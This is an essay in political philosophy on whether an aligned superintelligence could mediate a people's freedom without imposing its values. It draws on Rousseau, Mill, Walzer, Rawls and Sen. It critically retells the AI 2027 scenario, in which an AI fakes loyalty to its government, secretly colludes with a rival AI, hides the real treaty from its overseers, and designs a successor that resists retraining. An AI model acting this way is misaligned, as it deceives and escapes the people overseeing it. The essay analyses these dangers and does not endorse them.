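# Could an aligned superintelligence negotiate political freedom for a people without imposing its own values?

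## What the question asks and what the terms mean

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including politics and persuasion. Suppose somebody builds one that is aligned, meaning that it works as its builders intend, and it sets out to win more freedom for people whose government punishes them for speaking, organising or leaving. The question is whether it could help those people negotiate their freedom, on terms they chose, without slipping its own idea of a good society into the result. This is a more modest task than planning an uprising, which it could presumably do better than any revolutionary, but in some ways a harder one.

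We assume the superintelligence has good intentions, because the answer is obvious if it has bad ones. The remaining difficulties are fairly old political problems. Somebody has to have the standing to ask for help. People under a dictatorship have good reasons to hide what they think. Rulers rarely hand over power because someone explains that they should. And a party that argues far better than everyone else in a negotiation can get its way without the others noticing, and possibly without realizing it itself.

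No system in October 2026 fits the definition, and people disagree about how long that will last. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the nonprofit AI Futures Project, argued in July 2026 that superintelligence is probably only a few years away, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published the same month, it would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did nothing decisive. Both forecasts come from one team and are earlier than most. The philosophical problem is the same whatever the date, but everything known about machines that mediate or persuade comes from systems well short of superintelligence.

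### The coup in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, an earlier forecast by the same group (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), includes, almost in passing, a worked example of a superintelligence freeing a country. It narrates the coming years month by month and has two endings. In the "race" ending, a misaligned AI takes over. In the "slowdown" ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain stops to rebuild its systems so that people can follow their reasoning. By April 2028 it has Safer-4, a superintelligence that appears to do what its overseers want. A small Oversight Committee, which includes the President and several of his allies, controls Safer-4. China also has a superintelligence, DeepCent-2, whose loyalty to China is fake.

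In July 2028, while the two governments are negotiating over the arms race, DeepCent-2, without telling its Chinese masters, offers Safer-4 a deal. The machines divide the resources of space by relative strength, so most go to the American side. DeepCent-2 cares very little about what happens on Earth. If Safer-4 wants to overthrow the Chinese government and install an American puppet, DeepCent-2 will agree in exchange for "an extra few percent of resources".

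Neither AI trusts the other, so they need a way to enforce their bargain. They hide the enforcement inside a second, public treaty, a decoy that gives both governments almost everything they want. To enforce the decoy, they design a third AI, Consensus-1, which must put upholding its terms ahead of any later order or attempt to retrain it. Both countries then swap their chips for hardware that can run only Consensus-1. The new AI and hardware also secretly enforce the real treaty. Safer-4 gives the White House an accurate account of the whole conversation, while DeepCent-2 gives Beijing the decoy story.

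Around 2030, large pro-democracy protests break out in China. The Communist Party tries to suppress them, but its own AI systems sabotage the attempts. A bloodless, drone-assisted coup follows, and China holds democratic elections. The American and Chinese superintelligences "had been planning this for years". Much the same happens elsewhere, and countries join a federal world government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control.

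Kokotajlo and colleagues do not propose any of this. They say in two appendices that the slowdown ending is a forecast, their best guess at how humanity might muddle through with people still in charge, and that they don't endorse many of the choices in it. A critic complained in *se gyges response to ai 2027* that readers broadly took the piece as a recommendation whatever its authors intended, and pointed out that Vice President JD Vance had said he read it. Others thought the ending too optimistic to be a forecast. MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote in *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) that it contained "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". Even if those miracles happen and Safer-4 works, there is still something wrong with the coup, and it is easiest to see from the point of view of the people it frees.

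Nobody in China asked for the plan, knew about it or could refuse it. No dissident, exile party or reformist official had a part in it, and the only Chinese signatory was an AI that regarded the Chinese population as an annoyance. The government knew only about the decoy, which delighted the public. By the time anything became visible, the chips on both sides were running an AI bound to enforce terms that no Chinese person had seen.

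The protests come closest to a request, but the paper leaves open whether the crowds gathered of their own accord or the machines planned it. A protester in the square would have had no way to find out.

The bloodless coup in China frees a country without its people's consent, and the same method could be used to take one over. This is a problem even though the coup has a decent defense: nobody gets hurt, elections follow, and presumably many of the people concerned are glad. The method would work just as well without those benefits. Kokotajlo and colleagues recognize this. When they consider whether the Oversight Committee might use its AI to end democracy in the United States, they note that the AI could offer the committee conveniently non-violent ways of doing it, and they compare these to the coup in China.

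*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a survey of nine Chinese-language items from the first days after publication, found that many of them left out all references to China. One video covered most of the story but skipped the protests. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site where people seemed to be reading the English original, many commenters objected to the portrayal of China as the antagonist. These reactions show how little one can assume that Chinese people would be grateful for the scenario's coup, but they don't measure what Chinese people want. Zhihu users write under censorship, and those who approved of the coup would have been unwise to say so.

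The group's later recommendation, *AI 2040*, drops the secret bargain. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised it as a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, the blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes an open agreement between the two governments to put nearly all advanced chips in data centres that each side can audit. In his account, China has a reason to accept because it is losing the race and would gain from a tie. Once the AIs are trustworthy, they take over what he calls the sovereignty layer, which includes final say over nuclear weapons. The American president and "the paramount leader of China" continue to make day-to-day decisions.

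The recommendation has obvious advantages over a decoy treaty as a plan for avoiding catastrophe, but it isn't a plan for political freedom, and Alexander doesn't present it as one. Both rulers could refuse to agree, but the Chinese ruler would stay in power and the people under him would get whatever he signed. In the forecast, the population gains free elections but has no say in how they come about. Neither the forecast nor the recommendation describes a negotiation in which the population itself is a party.

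### Rousseau's lawgiver

Jean-Jacques Rousseau set out the underlying problem in 1762, in book II, chapter 7 of *The Social Contract*. He wrote that finding the best rules for a nation would require a "superior intelligence", and concluded that "it would take gods to give men laws" (English text from Standard Ebooks, *The Legislator*). This being would see all the human passions but feel none of them, and know our nature completely without sharing it. Its own happiness wouldn't depend on us, yet it would be willing to concern itself with ours.

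Rousseau's lawgiver drafts the laws but has no right to command anyone. A draft becomes law only when the people accept it in a free vote, and they can't give up that right even if they want to. Rousseau wanted different people to frame the constitution and hold office under it, because otherwise the framer's private aims would influence the laws.

This leaves the lawgiver only persuasion, which raises a second difficulty. Good institutions teach the citizens of a free country to value argument, compromise and the rights of people they dislike, but people would already need those habits to see why the institutions are worth having. As Rousseau put it in *Du contrat social*, the effect would have to become the cause. Since neither force nor reasoning will work, the lawgiver must rely on another kind of authority, one that can "persuader sans convaincre" (persuade without convincing). Rousseau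 says this is why the founders of nations have always credited the gods with their own wisdom.

This frank answer is, by most modern standards, a recommendation to deceive people for their own good. That is a form of paternalism, which means overriding or bypassing people's judgement about their own affairs for their benefit.

A superintelligence would fit Rousseau's description of the lawgiver better than any human founder has, and it wouldn't need to invent gods, because people might defer to it anyway. In *AI 2027*, some characters suggest asking the AI how society should be run. Others object that it could so easily talk humanity into its own vision that asking it amounts to letting it decide. Alexander defends taking this worry seriously in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025). He argues that the most charismatic person alive is the extreme of a bell curve, and that this extreme depends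 on the size of the population, so it would be a strange coincidence if it were also the limit of persuasion. This is only an argument from plausibility, but Rousseau's solution already looks bad if the lawgiver is only as persuasive as Moses.

A real superintelligence would differ from Rousseau's intelligence in one respect. Rousseau's has no stake in the outcome, while a real one would come from a particular company in a particular country, and some people would be able to instruct it. In the fictional scenario AI 2027, when DeepCent-2 asks about Safer-4's goal, the answer is a universe of colonies populated by Americans and their allies.

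### Aligned to whom, and free to do what

An AI system is aligned when it reliably does what some party wants. People often don't specify the party, and in this problem that omission hides most of the difficulty. The party could be the system's controllers, humanity as a whole, or the population living under the oppressive government. Safer-4 is aligned with its controllers, but to a voter in Chengdu it is an unusually capable foreign agent.

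In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee considers in March 2028 whether to rewrite the system's instructions to balance everyone's interests equally. The members mostly try to avoid answering whether "everyone" means all humans, only Americans, or some weighted compromise among their own views. In his account of *AI 2040*, Alexander lists three things that people might want aligned AIs to follow: their government's orders, the general will of humanity, or moral truths that the AIs discover for themselves. Each has a drawback for a people seeking freedom. A system that follows its government's orders serves that government's foreign policy. One that follows humanity's general will could side with the rest of the world against the people it is supposed to be helping. A system that works out moral truths for itself might be right, but it would then have a standing reason to overrule those people.

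In this report, political freedom means being able to speak, organise, leave, and remove those who govern, all without being punished for it. The definition is deliberately narrow. It leaves out prosperity and equality, and it doesn't prescribe parties, a presidency or a secular state. It still isn't neutral, because some people would put religious law or national unity above the power to remove a government. A mediator that pursued these freedoms regardless of those people's views would be imposing a value, even if a popular one. The definition also raises a problem with the end of the *AI 2027* story, where Chinese voters can remove the government in Beijing but nothing suggests that they can remove the Americans who control the world government above it.

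Changes of political order differ in who agreed to them:

- Imposed reform happens without the population's agreement, whether by force, by secret arrangement or by a ruler's decree. A decree that gives people exactly what they had always wanted still counts.
- Negotiated reform is a change on which the ruler and some of his opponents agree. The population may or may not have agreed as well.
- Consented reform is a change that the population has accepted through a procedure in which it could have said no.

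The last two can overlap, and the difference between them is easy to miss. Opposition leaders can negotiate a settlement that their own supporters would have voted down. The coup in *AI 2027* is imposed reform, arranged in secret. The elections afterwards let people choose who governs within the new order, which is very valuable, but nobody asked them to approve the order itself.

### Ruler, liberator, mediator

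A superintelligence with good intentions could act as a ruler, a liberator or a mediator. A ruler makes the decisions and enforces them. A liberator removes the existing ruler on the people's behalf and then, if all goes well, steps back. A mediator helps the parties reach an agreement that any of them could refuse.

In practice, a ruler, a liberator and a mediator differ in what they do when somebody refuses. A ruler overrides the refusal. A liberator doesn't need the old regime's agreement and often doesn't wait for the population's. When a mediator gets a final refusal, there is no deal, and people go on living under the government they had. Anyone who prefers mediation has to acknowledge this drawback.

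Human politics keeps these roles somewhat separate, because a diplomat doesn't usually command an army. One AI system could hold all of them at once, and could move from one to another without anybody choosing it. At the June 2028 summit in *AI 2027*, the AIs are officially advisers, some of them speaking through earpieces, but they steer the talks on both sides. A month later they are writing the treaty, and soon afterwards their joint creation is enforcing it. Even a system that only ever mediated could still act as liberator, and the ruler it was dealing with would know that. Philosophers use the term "domination" for living under a power that could interfere at will, even if it never does. Replacing a dictator with a benevolent machine doesn't obviously end domination in this sense.

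### Four tests

Calling a system a mediator settles nothing, so the claim needs conditions that one can check. Four of them follow from the definitions above.

1. Someone entitled to ask for the change did ask for it. Sympathy on the part of the AI or its controllers is no substitute.
2. The aims came from the population. A lucky match between what the mediator wanted and what people would have chosen doesn't pass, because nothing would have corrected the mediator if the match had failed.
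3. Nobody's agreement came from threats or manipulation. This covers the ruler as well as the ruled.
4. The people can refuse the result beforehand and undo it later.

The *AI 2027* coup fails all four tests. The last failure may be the worst, because Consensus-1 is designed so that no later order can change the terms. Alexander raised the general form of that danger when he wondered whether AIs that can bind themselves to treaties might end war or lock everyone into a regime that nobody intended. Rousseau's lawgiver does better. He passes the first test if a city invites him, and people can refuse his laws in a free vote. But he fails the third when he attributes those laws to the gods, and he may also fail the second, because his task is to give people an outlook they don't yet have.

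Few settlements between human beings would fully pass all four tests, because rulers seldom give ground without some pressure and the people who speak for a population have rarely been elected to do so. The tests are therefore matters of degree, and failing one doesn't prove that a change was worse than no change. They show how far a mediator has moved towards acting as a liberator or a ruler. They also conflict with each other. The harsher a government is, the fewer people can safely ask for anything, so a strict reading of the first test would benefit a dictator who had jailed everyone who might ask.

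## Who may ask for the change, and what may be asked for

### Mill and Walzer on staying out

The best-known argument against freeing other people is in Mill's *A Few Words on Non-Intervention*, an essay from December 1859. Mill had no liking for despots, but he argued that, as a general rule, a free country is not justified in helping another people fight their own rulers for free institutions.

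His reason was that freedom lasts only where people are determined to keep it, and the only good evidence of that determination is that enough of them will face hardship and danger to win it. He predicted that if foreigners gave them freedom, some general or group of conspirators would soon take it away, perhaps keeping a parliament in name only. He also thought the struggle did people good, because they grow attached to what they have made sacrifices for. He knew the obvious reply, that nobody learns to be free while enslaved. He agreed that it would settle the matter if intervention really made people free, but he didn't believe it did.

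Two of Mill's exceptions bear on mediation. Outsiders may step in when a foreign army is holding a people down, as Russia's did in Hungary, because the contest then doesn't show what the people themselves will fight for. And when a civil war drags on without a winner, the neighbours may demand a settlement on fair terms. His example is Portugal, where England stepped in just as the popular party had gained the upper hand, and the parties weren't free to refuse. It looked like a dishonest rescue of the government, but within a few years the rebel leaders were ministers. Mill comes closest here to approving of a mediator, and he judges the intervention by how things turned out.

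Mill had no objection to supporting a foreign people with "the moral support of its opinion", so a superintelligence that only talked would seem to comply with his rule against intervention. I doubt the rule was meant for that case, since Victorian England's opinion never carried nearly as much weight as a superintelligence's would. If the superintelligence persuaded a ruler to grant freedom while the people did nothing, they would also miss the struggle that Mill thought would make their freedom last.

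In the essay, Mill, who had spent his career at the East India Company, confined the rule to "civilized" nations. He wrote that barbarians have no rights as a nation except a right to be made fit to become one. A superintelligence would stand to humanity roughly as he thought Britain stood to India, and it could adopt his reasoning unchanged. Anyone who borrows his argument has to leave out this exception. The essay's opening, reprinted in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXI*, describes England as a power that mediates in other nations' quarrels and wants nothing for itself, and complains that foreigners can't believe it. A mediator with good intentions should expect the same distrust.

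Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, rebuilt the argument in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), basing it on rights instead of Mill's prediction. As Renzo explains in *Revolution and Intervention*, Walzer holds that outsiders may use force to stop a government from massacring its own people. Under what philosophers call ordinary oppression, the people may rebel but outsiders may not invade. Renzo's example is Egypt after the 2013 coup, with tens of thousands in prison and hundreds sentenced to death in mass trials. On Walzer's view the Egyptians are "as free not to fight as they are free to rebel", and that freedom doesn't pass to foreigners, least of all when they act on their own initiative.

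Most philosophers who have written about this since Mill disagree with him. One objection is that repression can stop a people from ever freeing itself. A failed revolt may show only that the secret police are effective. Walzer had argued that outsiders should presume some fit between a community and its government. The philosopher David Luban replied in 1980 that a boot also comes to fit the face it stands on. Technology has strengthened the objection. Mill pictured rulers who needed their own countrymen to hold the people down, so a government nobody would serve would eventually fall. A government that can use machines for surveillance and policing needs far fewer willing servants, so its survival is weaker evidence of what people want.

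The other objection is that a people can still have the right to refuse outside intervention after its state has lost that right. Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman argue that a state which has lost the right to rule its citizens has also lost its right to keep outsiders away. Renzo accepts this about the state but says that the right to self-determination always belonged to the people, who keep it even when their government loses its right to rule. He points out that we object to colonial rule even where the colonists respect everybody's basic rights, which would be odd if self-determination didn't matter.

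In his view this right can be outweighed, but outsiders who override it may still owe an apology or compensation. They may also have to offer the oppressors concessions before resorting to force, even if the concessions would leave the outsiders worse off than a war would. This is one of the most direct arguments for negotiating in the literature on armed intervention.

### Must the oppressed agree to be helped?

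If the right belongs to the people, the natural next step is to ask them. *Intervention and Consent* (Parry, 2025) starts with an example in which Angie is unjustly attacking Vicky. Robert is walking past and could stop Angie by force, but Vicky, who knows what she is doing, tells him not to. Perhaps she is a pacifist, or perhaps she and Robert have a troubled history. Many people think he should respect her wishes. Intervening would not wrong Angie, but it is Vicky's life and she gets to decide who defends it. Several philosophers have concluded that a population under a brutal government has the same say over its rescuers.

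A population can't answer as easily as Vicky. If people could openly debate whether they wanted rescuing, they would hardly need it, so demanding their explicit consent would again favour the harshest governments. Their answer might also be worth little, because they have been lied to or threatened. Parry imagines North Koreans who overwhelmingly refuse help because they believe the Kim dynasty rules by divine right. He doubts that their refusal could settle the matter, though he admits that telling oppressed people they can't judge their own lives is deeply disrespectful.

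The usual response is to weaken the consent requirement. In *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, Parry (2017) requires only the absence of a valid refusal, the standard doctors use to treat an unconscious patient. Renzo requires more. A rescuer should first look for past consent, such as a treaty specifying who may intervene and how. If there is none, the rescuer should work out what the people would choose given the values they actually hold, so that a nation of pacifists wouldn't be freed by bombing. If the people have probably decided but can't communicate their decision, the rescuer may act on good evidence of it.

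Relying on past consent can turn out badly. Renzo's example of a treaty that grants such consent is the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, under which Cyprus let Greece, Turkey and Britain intervene to restore its constitutional order. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974, and the island is still divided. A superintelligence might be more inclined to rely on what people would choose, because it might be very good at predicting that. Renzo doesn't claim that such a prediction has the authority of actual consent. It only shows which kinds of help would fit a people's values, and a mediator that treated it as permission would never need to ask for anyone's consent.

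Parry describes a bolder suggestion from Allen Buchanan, a philosopher at the University of Arizona. Outsiders could intervene without consent, but only far enough to create conditions in which people can speak freely, for instance by imposing a ceasefire. They would then ask the people whether they want further intervention, and continue only with their genuine consent. Parry worries that by the time people can answer safely, continuing the intervention may no longer be justified. The problem is worse with political freedom, because people who can say without fear whether they want free speech already have a good part of it. The first stage would therefore give them some of what they are supposed to be asked about in the second.

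Buchanan doubted that there could be a principled threshold for how many people have to agree. Parry adapts a case from Altman and Wellman to show that majority rule is less obviously right than it looks. A kidnapper is torturing five members of a religious group. Four of them refuse rescue because they are committed to non-violence, but the fifth wants to be saved. Most people think the rescuer may shoot the kidnapper anyway, because the four have no right to condemn the fifth. Some philosophers conclude that one willing victim is enough, which amounts to dropping the requirement of consent, since there is always at least one.

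Parry's own view is that each person controls whether others may use that person's good to justify harming someone. A refusal therefore removes that person's benefit from the reasons for intervening, and the remaining benefits must justify the harms. Suppose that talks with a ruler could free ten million people but might set off a crackdown that kills a thousand. If nine million of the ten validly refuse, the mediator has to justify that risk by the benefit to the remaining million. How much consent is enough depends on how many people would gain, how many refuse and how many innocent people might get hurt. In some cases a single refusal could make the intervention unjustified. Bowen, in *Humanitarian Intervention, Other Defense, and Consent*, adds that even when enough people have agreed, the refusals of others should affect how the intervention is carried out.

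Nearly all of this is about war. A mediator doesn't use force, so it can meet a lower standard of consent, but it still needs some because its work can put people at risk. A frightened ruler may arrest anyone he suspects of talking to the machine, including people who wanted nothing to do with it. Parry suggests that weak consent may be enough where the abuses are extreme, the risk to the population is small and the outsiders only stop the immediate harm. Explicit consent may be needed where the abuses are milder, the risk is greater or the outsiders mean to rebuild institutions. Political reform is mostly rebuilding institutions. A mediator could reasonably start carrying messages if nobody had told it to stop, but that wouldn't be enough to justify drafting a constitution.

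Before it counts refusals, the superintelligence also has to decide whose refusals matter. Some philosophers would exclude the perpetrators, on the grounds that a torturer shouldn't get a vote on whether the torture continues. Renzo also excludes people who could have helped prevent the abuses without unreasonable sacrifice but didn't, including those who kept quiet because the regime protected their income. He counts only objections based on acceptable moral reasons, such as pacifism or a wish to protect valuable customs.

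I think this is a dangerous rule to give a mediator. After fifty years of dictatorship, many people have kept quiet and done fairly well. A mediator that could exclude them for complicity, or because it disapproved of their reasons, could produce almost any majority it wanted while sincerely following the rule.

### Who could give a mandate

People living under a dictatorship have no official way to give a mediator permission. A mandate could come from at least six sources, but none is satisfactory on its own.

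The government has the authority under international law to invite a mediator, who needs it to take part in the talks anyway. Its invitation shows that the ruler is willing to talk, which is valuable, but it doesn't show what his subjects want. Invitations can also be manufactured. Renzo lists the Soviet intervention in Czechoslovakia in 1968 among the well-known abuses of consent. A few hardline Communists had written to Moscow asking for help against their own party's reforms.

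Dissidents usually have a better claim on our sympathy, and some have gone to prison for the cause, but they are self-appointed. Revolutions tend to start with a small vanguard, such as the Bolsheviks or the Sandinistas, that tries to bring everyone else along. Renzo argues that when such a group starts a war it isn't acting for the political community, which had no part in the decision, so it needs authorisation much as a foreign army does. The same goes for a group that invites a superintelligence. Its members can speak for themselves and describe what is being done to them, but they can't make that decision for forty million other people.

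Exiles are easier to reach and can speak without fear, but they often left because they disagreed with the majority at home. Parry gives the example of the Cuban and Iranian communities in the United States, whose politics often differ from those of typical Cubans and Iranians. He also notes that exiles won't suffer the consequences if an intervention goes wrong. A mediator should listen to what exiles have witnessed, but be slow to treat them as the country's next government.

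An international body looks more impartial, and the obvious one is the UN Security Council. But any of its five permanent members can veto a mandate aimed at itself or an ally, so the Council is least useful to the people of the most powerful dictatorships. Renzo sees the need for alternatives and cites a proposal by Buchanan and Robert Keohane for treaties in which countries authorise one another in advance. Such a treaty might work for a democracy that fears a coup, but it does little for people whose ruler would never have signed one.

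A secret poll comes closest to asking the people themselves, if survey methods can protect those who answer. Renzo suggests using surveys such as *The People on War*, for which the International Committee of the Red Cross questioned people in 12 war-torn countries. But a poll is an awkward mandate under his own theory, because he holds that a people decides something only when its members deliberate or vote together, and adding up private opinions is neither. Forty million people who each tell a pollster that they want change haven't agreed on what the change should be or who may bargain for it. The mediator would also probably write the questions, which would give it a lot of influence over the answers.

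The AI's controllers are last on the list and the only ones who can switch it on. Parry notes that citizens whose resources fund an intervention may deserve a say in whether it happens. This gives the controllers and the voters behind them a reason to claim a veto, but no authority to ask on someone else's behalf, just as paying for an ambulance doesn't entitle a person to choose the patient's treatment.

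The six candidates are unreliable in different ways. A government wants to stay in power, exiles are out of touch, and people answering a poll don't deliberate together. A request that dissidents, exiles and an independently run poll all support is therefore much better evidence than a request supported by only one of them. It would still justify only a limited mandate, such as finding out more and exploring terms, and people could withdraw that mandate as it became safer for them to speak.

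### Who is North Korea?

The same problem arises with the other party to the negotiation. Suppose somebody proposes a grand bargain with North Korea, in which the stronger party adopts some of the weaker one's aims and the weaker one stops fighting in return. Theorists sometimes suggest that AI systems could settle conflicts this way, and the machines in *AI 2027* do something of the kind. Whether such a bargain is generous depends on who counts as North Korea. A bargain with the government might guarantee Kim Jong Un's rule forever, while the stronger party would have to get past him before it could bargain with the people. This question has to be answered before the talks begin, because whoever comes to the first meeting will have settled it.

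Officials in a dictatorship have their own careers and lives to protect, although it is sometimes useful to treat the regime as a single agent that wants to survive. Kim Jong Un had his uncle, Jang Song-thaek, executed in 2013, when many outsiders considered Jang the second most powerful man in North Korea. An official who proposes giving up weapons or loosening controls may be risking his life, even if the reform would benefit the state. A mediator that deals only with the regime as a whole will miss the officials who would accept a deal, but looking for them may get them killed.

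A mediator can take a side by how it describes the dispute. If it calls a small state's nuclear weapons "threatening" and a large state's "a deterrent", it has adopted the stronger party's view. The distinction may be defensible, since it is probably worse for a dictatorship to have the bomb than for a democracy. But a mediator that uses these words without noticing that they favor one side has brought somebody's values into the negotiation before anyone has made an offer.

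### Is freedom itself an imposed value?

Even if the mandate is valid, the superintelligence may want political freedom for everyone simply because it was built in California.

The liberal philosopher John Rawls took this worry seriously. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that liberal countries should tolerate some non-liberal countries, which he called "decent". A decent people doesn't attack its neighbours, and it secures basic human rights, including freedom from slavery and some freedom of conscience. It needn't hold elections, but its rulers must consult the groups that make up the society, listen to dissent and answer it seriously. His invented example, Kazanistan, is an Islamic country where only Muslims can hold high office but people of other faiths can practise without fear.

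Rawls thought tolerance meant more than not invading. He held that liberal peoples should treat Kazanistan as an equal, and that it was unreasonable for their governments to offer it subsidies as an incentive to become more liberal. That would rule out a fair amount of what a mediator trying to expand political freedom might offer.

Rawls didn't extend his tolerance to "outlaw states", which violate basic human rights, and most governments that would make anyone wish for a superintelligent mediator are in that category. The dispute is about what to ask of them. On Rawls's view, a mediator could press a brutal ruler until the country became decent, but should not then press for democracy. Critics reply that he tolerates peoples at the expense of the individuals in them. Kazanistan, his imagined example of a decent people, reserves its highest offices for Muslims, and foreigners' respect for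 her community may be little comfort to a non-Muslim who wants to be prime minister.

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that democracy is a universal value in the sense that people anywhere may have reason to see it as valuable, even if not everyone wants it already. Besides being worth having for its own sake, democracy gives rulers an incentive to listen, and Sen observed that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. It also lets people work out what they want by arguing with each other. This matters most for a mediator, because people who have never been allowed to discuss their political aims may not have fully formed them yet, and those aims will depend partly on the freedoms being negotiated.

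Sen was replying in part to politicians who appealed to "Asian values" in the 1990s. Lee Kuan Yew, who had governed Singapore for three decades, held that East Asian societies put family and social order ahead of individual liberty, and that Western democracy suited them badly. Sen answered that Asia is far too varied to have one set of values, and that it has old traditions of tolerance as well as of discipline. His best evidence came from India. Indira Gandhi suspended basic rights in 1975, and when she held an election in 1977, one of the poorest electorates in the world voted her out. Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean dissident who had survived a death sentence and would later become president, also rejected Lee's view.

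The people who spoke for Asian values were often the ones who would have lost power without them, which is suspicious. A better version of their argument is that people who enjoy free speech might still prefer capable officials chosen by examination to politicians chosen by election, even after a long and open debate. Sen shows that people have reason to value democracy, but not that they must rank it above everything else they have reason to value.

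Both sides would have to accept the result of an open debate, which suggests that a mediator could narrow its aim and ask only for political freedom in the limited sense defined earlier. People need that freedom to choose anything else for themselves. Whether they then vote for religious law or rule by examination is up to them.

This proposal is better than exporting a constitution, but it is still far from neutral, as Kazanistan, Rawls's imagined example of a decent hierarchical society, shows. Rawls required such societies to let people emigrate, so asking Kazanistan to do so would be uncontroversial. But Kazanistan hears dissent through recognised groups, so letting individuals speak and organise freely would change how the country works. Giving people the power to remove their rulers would abolish the system.

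The freedoms can also work against each other. When some 125,000 Cubans left in the boatlift of 1980, they gained freedom, but Fidel Castro also got rid of many people who might have opposed him. A right to remove the government doesn't settle who belongs to the electorate, and a vote can't settle it either, because someone has to decide who may vote first. A national minority might be able to vote out a president and still remain permanently under the majority that elected him.

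The hardest case is a free people that votes to give up its freedom. Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can be free to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his liberty to abolish it. Buchanan applies a similar idea to whole nations. In *Self-determination, revolution, and intervention* (2016), he rejects the view that outsiders must stop using force to shape the new order once the old regime has fallen. As Renzo reports in an earlier article on helping rebels, Buchanan would even let outsiders overrule the constitution a newly freed people had democratically chosen and impose another form of democracy, if nothing else would keep later choices open. Renzo thinks that properly respecting self-determination rules this out. Weltman (2019), in *Helping Buchanan on Helping the Rebels*, answers that Renzo relies too heavily on the analogy between a group and a single person,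 because the two differ in ways that matter. Weltman concludes that more interventions are permissible than Renzo allows.

The analogy seems weakest here. Someone who signs away his own future harms mainly himself, while a majority that abolishes elections also binds the minority and everybody's children. But a mediator that enforced Buchanan's rule would no longer be mediating. It would hold a permanent veto over a people's constitution, the kind of power it was supposed to remove. A mediator can warn people and urge them to make the decision reversible, but I think it then has to accept the vote.

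The case for the narrower aim is that it is easier to undo than the alternatives. People who can speak and vote can later choose to restrict both, whereas people who can do neither have no safe way to ask for them. This is a reason to put these freedoms first, even for someone who doesn't rank them highest. The argument is strongest for safe speech, which people need in order to ask for anything else, and fairly strong for the freedom to leave. It is weakest for the power to remove rulers, so a mediator should have clear evidence that the people want that power before demanding it. Putting these freedoms first still favours one side, and the mediator should say so openly.

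### What the developers have said

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which might build such a system, published the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He hoped that a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, use the resulting military superiority as a threat, and offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. The coalition's worst adversaries would be isolated and would eventually do better to take the deal. He also imagined AI helping dissidents directly, by giving everyone an adviser on non-violent resistance that dictators couldn't block.

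This is an attractive hope about outcomes, but it isn't a plan for mediation, because the people affected don't issue the invitation and the inducements go to governments. Rawls would have objected to the subsidies, and Mill would have objected to the likely result.

Amodei's later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is darker. He still wants democracies to have the stronger AI, and he names the Chinese Communist Party as the most worrying candidate for an AI-enabled dictatorship. But he spends much more time than before on the danger that democracies will turn the same tools on their own citizens, and he wants firm limits on domestic surveillance and propaganda. He also includes AI companies, one of which he runs, among those who might seize too much power. This shift weakens the assumption that a system under democratic control can be trusted with another country's future.

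The companies' rules for their models are more cautious than the essays. In its January 2026 constitution for its AI model, Claude, Anthropic observes that illegitimate rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, from soldiers to clerks, and that AI could make those people unnecessary. It wants Claude to act as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help such rulers, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Mill's argument is weaker if rulers no longer need people's cooperation, and Claude's refusal is meant to preserve that check on them.

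Claude is meant to judge whether someone is gaining power legitimately by considering whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether it is used openly. The coup in *AI 2027* would fail on process and openness. Most dictatorships would fail too, so the same criteria would count against helping one strengthen its control. On pluralism, Anthropic asks Claude to help people on their own terms and to act in ways that people with very different outlooks could reasonably accept.

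OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, stated the limit more bluntly in its 2025 versions. A model may pursue only the goals that its instructions give it, and must not take it upon itself to enforce laws or morality or steer users towards an agenda of its own. OpenAI also committed to keeping humanity in control of how people use AI, and to not letting anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life. A system that followed these rules wouldn't try to liberate anyone on its own initiative, so it would avoid one way of failing the test of having been asked.

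Neither company wrote its rules with this task in mind, and the rules don't say how a people could give a model a mandate. Both documents rank the parties whose instructions count: the developer, then the businesses that build on the model, then the users. The people of an oppressed country are none of these unless they use the product. Under the present rules, a model should take their interests into account, as it should anyone's, but it doesn't have to treat their demand to stop as an instruction, as it would if the demand came from the customer who sent it to mediate.

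## Finding out what people want when it is dangerous to say

Even a mediator whose only mandate is to find out more has to ask questions, and in a dictatorship a truthful answer can cost someone a job or lead to a few years in prison. Many people will therefore publicly state preferences they don't hold, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. The Czech dissident Václav Havel gave an example in 1978. A greengrocer puts a sign saying "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. He doesn't particularly care about the workers of the world and mainly wants the authorities to leave him alone, but to everyone who walks past he looks like another supporter of the government.

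### Why almost nobody expected 1989

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argued that people who dislike their government hide it as long as the opposition looks weak. A government that seems unshakeable can therefore collapse after a trivial event slightly increases visible opposition. In 1991 Kuran applied the theory to the 1989 collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe. In his account, people weigh the discomfort of hiding their views against the danger of speaking. The danger falls as the crowd grows, because the police can't arrest everyone, so each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before they will join.

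The sociologist Mark Granovetter pointed out in the 1970s that small differences in thresholds can have enormous effects. Imagine ten people in a town square. One woman will protest whatever anybody else does, so her threshold is 0. The other nine have thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9. When she starts shouting, the man with threshold 1 joins her. That makes two protesters, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and it continues until all ten are protesting.

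Now suppose everything is the same except that the man who needed one companion needs two, perhaps because his daughter has just applied to university. The woman starts shouting as before, but nobody is willing to be the second protester, so she shouts alone until the police take her away. The ten people have practically the same opinions in both cases, but a visitor would see a revolution in the first and a lone crank in the second.

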